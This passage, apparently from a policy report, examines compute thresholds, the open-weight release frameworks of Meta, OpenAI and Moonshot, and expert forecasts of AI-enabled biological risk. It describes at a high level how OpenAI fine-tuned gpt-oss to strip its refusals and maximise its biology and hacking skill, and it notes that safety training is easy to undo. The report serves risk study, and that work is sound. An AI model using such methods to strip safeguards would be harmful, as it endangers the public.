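The government carried out part of the first step and part of the second. It tested models and compared open-weight ones with closed ones, but it published no portfolio of risks with a threshold for each. CAISI did not announce beforehand that any score would lead to a restriction, a warning or any other response. The absence of federal restrictions is therefore not evidence that open-weight models stayed below a government threshold.

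The states have gone further in collecting evidence. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law as a dilemma, in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting too long may leave people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions, but like NTIA's plan, it does not specify what evidence would be enough to stop a release.

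Under a draft federal bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill sets numerical thresholds for harm and ties them to an action, but someone would still have to decide how likely the harm must be before a model "threatens" it.

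### Why legislators counted operations

The only numerical thresholds in federal policy came from Biden's order. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order did not ban the release of any model, and its thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better ones.

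SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down any model still under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold.

Legislators favored compute as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody can test a model until it exists. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ excluded existing models and applied to the next generation. Seger and colleagues had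 worried about that same generation but gave no way to identify it.

Outsiders can often check an open-weight model's training compute. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model trains on). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well under the threshold.

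Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as narrower. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

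### Frontier models below the line

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave the strongest evidence so far that this threshold is in the wrong place. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

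The statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov made this point in reply to backslashN and guessed that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos were above the line. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The statement and Sacks's figure could both be right if he meant the very largest models.

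SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not meet that definition. Anthropic would still be subject to the law's other duties as long as it had trained at least one model above that threshold. But the law would not cover a developer that had never trained such a model, or its open-weight models, however capable they were.

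Predictions tied to compute have a similar problem. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that a serious attack would occur within a year of the first release of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an efficient developer released a dangerous model trained with half that compute and an attack followed, the prediction would be called off, even though its author had been right about the danger. If a wasteful developer released a mediocre model trained with twice that compute and no attack followed, the author would lose points even though no dangerous model had been released.

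The capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute also rises over time. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take an eighth as many three years later, about 1.3 × 10²⁵. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which would reduce the figure to about 5 × 10²³. On either estimate, a compute threshold is hard to interpret without a date.

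Open-weight models show the same drift. In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Meta's model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used.

It may also be impossible to tell whether a closed model has crossed the threshold. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for its Claude Opus 4 models, but concluded after Kaplan's post that some of them probably took fewer than 10²⁶. This is difficult partly because chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, so the count depends on the precision the developer used. A forecaster who wants a judge to use a compute figure should specify who will supply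 it.

### Compute as a first filter

NTIA expected any numerical measure to become outdated, and described operation counts as "a first step to distinguish models that deserve further scrutiny". As an example, it noted that Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, outperformed the seventy-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. This is strong evidence against using parameters as a threshold but much weaker evidence against using compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. By the standard estimate, the two models took similar amounts of compute to train, about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B and 8 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B.

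A threshold used as a filter can be less accurate than one used as a final test, because a false alarm only means that a developer runs some unnecessary safety tests. The threshold can therefore be low enough to catch nearly all the models that matter, and the tests then show what those models can do. Kaplan's figures suggest that 10²⁶ is now too high for this purpose.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Anthropic's draft bill sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks thinks large companies could afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals. If algorithms keep improving, developers will get more capable models each year from the same 10²⁵ operations, which strengthens the case for testing those models.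 But if compute also keeps getting cheaper, more small companies will cross the threshold, as Sacks fears. How much this would hurt them depends mostly on what the law requires of a developer whose model turns out to be harmless.

Nesov offered a partial defence of the higher line. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶. All of these numbers are guesses. Still, a fixed line can work for a while if the dangerous capabilities first appear in the largest models. It would stop working once algorithms improved further, and open-weight developers, who arrive later, would benefit from those improvements.

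Regulators could also look at companies instead of individual models. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A regulator could easily identify a company of that size, even if each of its models stayed below 10²⁶. This would work less well for open-weight models, since a much smaller company can release one.

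Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Such limits would account for better algorithms but not for what happens later in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they already do.

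A forecaster making a prediction about open weights can use compute to choose which models get tested, but the condition should be a test result. The forecaster might write that evaluators will test every open-weight model above 10²⁵ operations, and that the prediction applies once one of them reaches a stated score. This rule would miss a dangerous model below 10²⁵ operations, so it should also let evaluators add models that do unusually well on public benchmarks.

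## Release thresholds set by Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot

The US government never announced a level of capability at which it would act, but Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have each described a kind of model whose weights they would withhold. All three have published the weights of other large models. Such a limit should be easier to score than a warning about attacks, because the developer decides the outcome and anyone can see whether the weights are out. Whether a model has reached the limit is harder to check, since the developer usually designs the test, runs it and interprets the result.

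### Meta's case for openness

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1 405B. He argued that developers want models they can modify and run on their own machines, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes his remark in the letter that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for companies that sell access to closed models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

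Zuckerberg proposed judging a model's safety by whether it could do more harm than information that anyone can quickly find with a search engine. He also expected large institutions, which have more computing power, to keep smaller bad actors in check as long as everyone had similar models. But in an interview that April with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had said Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in kind and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. He did not say how Meta would recognise such a change.

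Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. It sorted models into three levels of risk and attached a consequence to each. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which kept the levels but changed some of the consequences. Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and work back to "threat scenarios" that could lead to them.

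| Level | Definition in 2026 | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would help | Stop development | Continue only if catastrophic risks are at an acceptable level |
| High | Deployment could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
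| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially | Release | Deploy |

The 2025 version also let Meta release a model after reducing its risk to moderate, so the change at the high level is smaller than it appears. For open weights, the decision depends on which safeguards count. A downloaded copy does not include the filters and monitoring in Meta's own app, so the same model could be acceptable in the app but unacceptable as open weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the framework covers both open and closed releases.

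The framework is weak as a resolution rule because "substantially" has no numerical definition, Meta has no fixed set of tests, and two of its executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level. The framework's baseline is much clearer. Meta includes an outcome only if people could not bring it about at the same scale and cost with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", so the availability of a rival's model does not lower the risk Meta assigns to its own.

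### Muse Spark, closed in April and open in October

Zuckerberg became more cautious about releasing models openly before Meta had a model that tested the framework. In July 2025, he wrote that AI far more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, Meta had put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI, hired its founder to run a new lab, and begun an expensive attempt to catch up with its rivals.

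The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark found the model unsuitable for open sourcing in its current form. The underlying result appears in a later report on a sister model, Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology when it tested either model without safeguards, and it relied on safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate in its own app. As with Anthropic's precautions of 2025, this result is better evidence of the tester's uncertainty than of the model's capabilities.

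In July, Meta (2026) rated the successor, Muse Spark 1.1, high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them, and again released it without the weights. The policy changed on 10 August, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised those of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI.

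Meta released the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. It wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had received extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta put detailed results in the model card (the technical summary that accompanies the weights) and promised a full evaluation report.

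That sentence could mean two things. The model may have been only a moderate risk even without safeguards, in which case Meta could release it under its own rules without relying on any. Or it may have been a high risk, like version 1.1, and Meta judged that the extra safety training reduced the risk to moderate. Because users can easily undo safety training, the second reading would justify a release only if Meta had shown that the protection withstands a determined attempt to remove it.

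### Threshold or commercial interest

Commercial interest could also explain the whole sequence. The Next Web (2026) suggested in April that Meta had closed Muse Spark to stop rivals copying its design while Meta was trying to catch up, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions. That reason had weakened by October, because Meta had released a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open. The news aggregator AiSeek (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the open model fell short of Muse Wonder.

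The two explanations are difficult to separate because the most capable model is usually also the most valuable. A company worried about either danger or profit would keep its best model closed and open its older ones. The two concerns would lead to different decisions about a model that is dangerous but no longer worth much, or one that is harmless but worth a lot.

Muse Spark Open may be an example of the first kind. If Meta's full report rates it as high risk without safeguards, and Meta did not test what happens when someone modifies the weights, the threshold did not stop Meta from releasing the model once it had lost its commercial value. If the report shows moderate risk even after hostile modification, the threshold explanation is still possible, but Meta should be able to explain what changed since July, when version 1.1 reached the high level. Meta might have removed dangerous material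 from the training data or found that its earlier tests overstated the danger.

Muse Wonder could be an example of the second kind. If Meta found it to be a moderate risk without safeguards and still kept it closed, safety was not the reason. Meta would not have broken a promise, because the framework permits the release of moderate-risk models but does not require it. The same applies to Muse Spark 1.3, released in September. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open that model.

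Internal records would be better evidence than either comparison. If Meta's executives decided to keep Muse Spark closed before the safety results came in, the results cannot have been the cause. A whistleblower or a court case might reveal these records, but Meta could settle much of the question by publishing the level each of its models reached without safeguards, including the closed models.

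Based on the public announcements alone, commercial interest is a slightly better explanation, because it accounts for both the closing and the opening without any change in the safety evidence. But this does not show that the threshold was meaningless. Meta's tests gave it sufficient reason to withhold the weights in April, and Zuckerberg had said two years earlier, when Meta was releasing its best models, that he would withhold a model for such a reason.

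Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now test modified versions of Muse Spark Open, which outsiders could not do in April. They do not have to take Meta's word for the level. In 2024 Zuckerberg claimed this as one of the benefits of openness, though it comes too late to affect the decision.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran that kind of test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker can modify. They therefore asked how capable gpt-oss could become if someone modified it to cause harm, and whether it would then exceed the capabilities of existing models.

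OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's staff then played this attacker, producing versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as good at biology or hacking as they could make them. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near a worrying level.

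They judged the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. The policy allows OpenAI to deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. For an open-weight model, this comes close to a ban on release, since nobody can guarantee that the safeguards will stay in place.

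The study compared results against OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It matched or beat the open-weight models on all four, and was clearly better on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. SecureBio, which had taken part in the 2023 Llama 2 experiment, helped run four more tests. On those, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web access. It answered many written questions as well as human experts, but was worse than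 they were at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test. On the simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers attributed this to general weaknesses, such as giving up too early and managing time badly, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

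Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added at most a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models and that its marginal risk was small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method at OpenAI's invitation but did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

The argument is that o3 is below High and the modified gpt-oss is no better than o3 overall, so gpt-oss is below High too. There is a good deal of evidence for the second premise. The first is OpenAI's own judgement, and o3 was not far below High. On 17 July, less than three weeks before the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six to twelve months, they would reach that level between January and July 2026.

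OpenAI's tests also don't match its threshold. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, but its tests had no human participants and consisted mostly of harmless questions about skills an attacker would need. OpenAI removed the safeguards from its model, whereas the 2024 RAND study had participants and a comparison group but used models with their safeguards on. A stronger study would have participants use a model without safeguards and include a comparison group.

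The researchers listed other limits. Their training data were narrow, their tools were simple, and a real attacker might find improvements they had missed. They had also modified only their own model, which made gpt-oss look more capable relative to the Chinese models than it was. This makes the estimate of marginal risk more cautious, because it exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. It does not correct the comparison with the High threshold, where OpenAI's staff may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

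### Moonshot's limit on hacking skills

Moonshot AI set a narrower limit. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. It planned to publish the full weights by 4 November.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which allows an unusually direct estimate of their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it or see whether the tasks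 resemble real attacks.

Whether Moonshot kept to its limit depends on which models count as the frontier. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, so it kept to the limit if those count, but the uncut version might have done so too. If the frontier includes only models that anyone can download, the best was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7% by Moonshot's figures.

| Compared with | Its score | K3.1 Pro as released | K3.1 Pro without the cuts |
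|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open-weight model | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher | 57.2 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower | 4.8 points higher |

On the narrower reading, the release would have extended the frontier without the cuts, but with them it stayed behind. The table also shows that the verdict depends heavily on the baseline. The release was a large improvement on Moonshot's own model from three months earlier but added nothing beyond DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek had not released V4.1-Flash, Moonshot's model might have extended the frontier even with the cuts.

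The jump from K3 also matters for how developers test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after initial training on text. K3's weights had been public since the summer, when UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest frontier models. Anyone who downloaded K3 therefore had a model whose score its developer could raise from 33.3% to 90.5% in about three months. Most attackers have far fewer resources and much less data than Moonshot, but a test of K3 as released greatly understated what a well-funded group might make of it. OpenAI tested a modified model for this reason.

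The same point limits what the cuts can achieve, because someone with suitable data could train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot left out. OpenAI had roughly halved the biological text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets and found no clear drop in the model's biology scores compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. Moonshot's cuts had a visible effect, but they came at a later stage of training and in a different subject, so the two results do not contradict each other.

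### Small steps and a moving baseline

Moonshot and OpenAI both compared their models with what was already available, as the marginal-risk approach requires. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each new open-weight model adds 10% to the risk left by the last, the total risk rises by 61% after five releases (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) and more than doubles after eight, even though no developer added more than 10%.

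| Release | Risk, if it was 100 at the start | Increase over the last release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and real risk may not grow so smoothly. If an attacker needs ten skills and the models supply nine, a better model may add almost no risk until one supplies the tenth. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a High level "even without any clear step change improvements".

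Measurement error makes such a series harder to notice. Some tests in OpenAI's study had margins of error of several percentage points, so a developer that finds no significant difference between its model and the best existing one may have missed a real increase of a few points. Five developers in a row could each miss such an increase and honestly report no significant difference. Five releases would not take long. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) dates the releases of two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to 16 July and 18 August, about a month apart.

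OpenAI was satisfied that gpt-oss did not "significantly" advance the frontier, a standard that allows small advances. Moonshot's aim, on the narrower reading, was not to advance it at all. If every developer followed Moonshot's rule, the best open-weight model would get no more capable, however many new ones came out. But the rule sets no fixed limit on danger, so if DeepSeek advances the frontier, Moonshot can release a model that matches it.

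Meta's fixed baseline avoids this. Its framework compares a model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so the fifth developer would have to count all five increases, 61% in total. But Meta might then hold back a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

### When equals are already public

Supporters of open weights reply that withholding a model changes little once others like it are public, because an attacker will use the best model available. If a model at 85.7% is free to download, withholding one at 81.0% protects nobody and deprives researchers, start-ups and defenders of its use. Meta could have made this argument in October. Leaving aside Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, Lambert counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones. Even with those two included, the best American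 open-weight models were behind the best Chinese ones.

The marginal-risk reply is good when the rival model is similarly capable and has open weights. It is weaker when the rival is closed, because the developer can still intervene. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 is therefore weaker evidence about marginal risk than its comparison with the Chinese open-weight models, some of which gpt-oss improved on.

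Models with the same score may also differ in who can use them. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, too many for most people's equipment to run. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and, according to Meta, runs on two Apple desktop computers. A model can make a given level of skill available to more people without raising the highest score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their study did not capture differences such as how easy a model is to run or modify.

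The reply also can't justify a release by the first developer to cross a threshold, because no equally capable model is public at that point. If that developer expects a rival to cross within weeks, it may decide that releasing first only makes the capability public a few weeks sooner, and the rival may reason the same way. Each could be right about its own release, but both models would have come out later if both developers had waited.

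Developers could solve much of this problem by comparing each new model with both the best open-weight model already available and the tools that existed on a fixed date. The first comparison shows what withholding the new model would achieve. The second shows how much uplift successive models have added in total. Forecasters need the second because a prediction of "significant uplift" can become harder to fulfil with each release if uplift is measured only against the latest open-weight model.

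## Expert forecasts of biological risk once a capability is reached

The release limits at Meta and OpenAI describe how much a model would help someone who wants a biological weapon. They don't include an estimate of how much likelier an attack becomes once a model gives that help, so they can't be used to judge whether the benefits of withholding the weights outweigh the drawbacks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected such estimates, which warnings of this kind had mostly lacked in 2023.

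### The questions and the answers

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

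The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post from later in 2025, also gives some of the superforecasters' answers.

| Scenario | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 0.38% |
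| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza, plans plausible attacks, and helps non-experts obtain the DNA 90% of the time | 2.3% | 3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | not given |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | not given |

The median expert thought an epidemic would be five times as likely if an AI model did well on the troubleshooting test. The superforecasters thought the risk would nearly double.

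The experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a test (1.5%) than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus (1.25%), although the second is a much greater achievement. With 46 experts, the difference could easily be noise. But the answers suggest that the experts had a general sense that capable AI would raise the risk above 1%, and did not distinguish finely between capabilities.

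The safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. The study's headline finding lists two of them, measures against jailbreaking and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The institute's fuller description adds a third, a requirement that frontier models have closed weights, which it combined with the anti-jailbreaking measures. Combining them makes sense because users can retrain a downloaded model to bypass those measures, but the 0.4% figure doesn't show how much closing the weights would contribute. Supporters of open weights could accept the forecast and argue that DNA screening accounts for most of the reduction, since it applies to every customer whatever model they used.

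### The virology test

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes as the organisation's flagship project of the year. Test-takers are given problems that come up in virology experiments and must say what went wrong or what to do next. The test is meant to measure practical knowledge that textbooks leave out and that virologists usually learn in the lab.

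*AI and Biological Risk* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialties. The threshold in the forecast was higher, because AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists. Williams and colleagues ran a further study with SecureBio to measure how well such teams do, and found that o3 had reached the threshold by April 2025.

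Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030, but it happened within months of the survey, more than five years earlier than they predicted. The institute measured the teams only after collecting the forecasts, so some of the error may have come from participants overestimating the virologists.

The threshold did not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, and o3 is closed. By November 2026, Reflection had reported that its open-weight model Beam was among the highest-scoring models on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also cautions that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

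### What can be scored so far

The study's predictions about when AI would reach the threshold have been scored, but its predictions about how much the risk would then rise and how much safeguards would reduce it have not.

| Prediction | When someone can score it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match the best virologists after 2030 | When AI matches them, or when 2030 ends | Wrong. It happened by April 2025 |
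| If AI matches them by early 2026, the risk in 2028 is 1.5% instead of 0.3% | After 2028 | Condition met, outcome open |
| If AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards cut the risk in 2028 from 1.25% to 0.4% | After 2028, if AI has that ability and governments require the safeguards | Conditions not met |

A participant whose median date was after 2030 must have given less than a 50% chance that AI would match the virologists by 2030. The Brier score for that forecast is worse than 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast.

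The risk estimate can be scored in 2029, but the score will barely distinguish a forecast of 1.5% from one of 0.3%. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the two forecasts score 0.0002 and 0.00001. If an epidemic occurs, they score 0.970 and 0.994. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% can't be observed, because that would require comparing 2028 with a version of the same year in which AI had failed the virology test.

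The increase may also reflect more than the test result. Someone who expected AI to pass in the 2030s had to imagine a world where it passed by early 2026, and AI in that world would presumably be better at many other things too.

The experts expected AI to pass the test much later than it did, which could mean that they underestimate the danger of a model that passes, or that they overestimate it. They may have expected a late date because they thought only a very capable AI could pass, and such an AI would be dangerous for many reasons. If a model with weaker general abilities can pass, then passing indicates less danger than they assumed. Deciding between these explanations requires finding out whether models that do well on the test actually help people in a laboratory.

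### From a threshold to a yearly risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a co-author of the forecasting study, tried to show where an increase in risk would come from. He considered only "lone wolves", meaning groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defined an epidemic as at least 10,000 deaths, which is lower than the institute's threshold of 100,000.

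His scenario has two thresholds. In the laboratory, a randomised trial must find that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. In planning, AI must help such people write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's study.

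The model multiplies six numbers:

- A, the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for equipment
- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- O, the share of those who could also obtain materials and avoid detection in the real world
- R, the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- E, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- D, the number of deaths if it does

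Multiplying the first five gives the yearly probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that by D gives the expected number of deaths. Among people with science degrees, the number capable before AI is 20 million × 1% × 26%, or 52,000. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, and a fifth of the attempts cause an epidemic, the yearly risk from this group is about 0.03%.

Once AI crosses the thresholds, L rises from 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubled R, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed. The risk from the group becomes 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20%, or about 0.69%. The same calculation for all three groups in the model gives the following.

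| Group | People (A) | Could make the virus (L) | Could manage the rest (O) | Would try, per million per year (R) | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |
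| Total | | | | | 0.16% → 1.14% |

Righetti's own totals, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran simulations that drew each number from a range. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the increase at about $100 billion.

AI changes the source of most of the risk from the small group of biologists with doctorates to the much larger group with bachelor's degrees. This is why so many capability thresholds refer to novices.

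The table also shows that most of the increase in risk depends on assumptions the trial would not test. If only the tested number changes, with L rising to 11% for people with bachelor's degrees, the total risk rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. That rise is about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would be tempted to try. These are reasonable guesses, but a sceptic could accept the trial result and still reject them.

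R is the weakest number because nobody has good data on how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence, including past plots with other weapons and attempts to assassinate US presidents, and got answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. His 90% ranges for the total risk are therefore wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and 0.15% to 12.75% after. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is only partly independent.

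The higher figure applies if nobody adds new safeguards, including defences outside the model such as DNA screening. That condition is more realistic for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### A trial in a real laboratory

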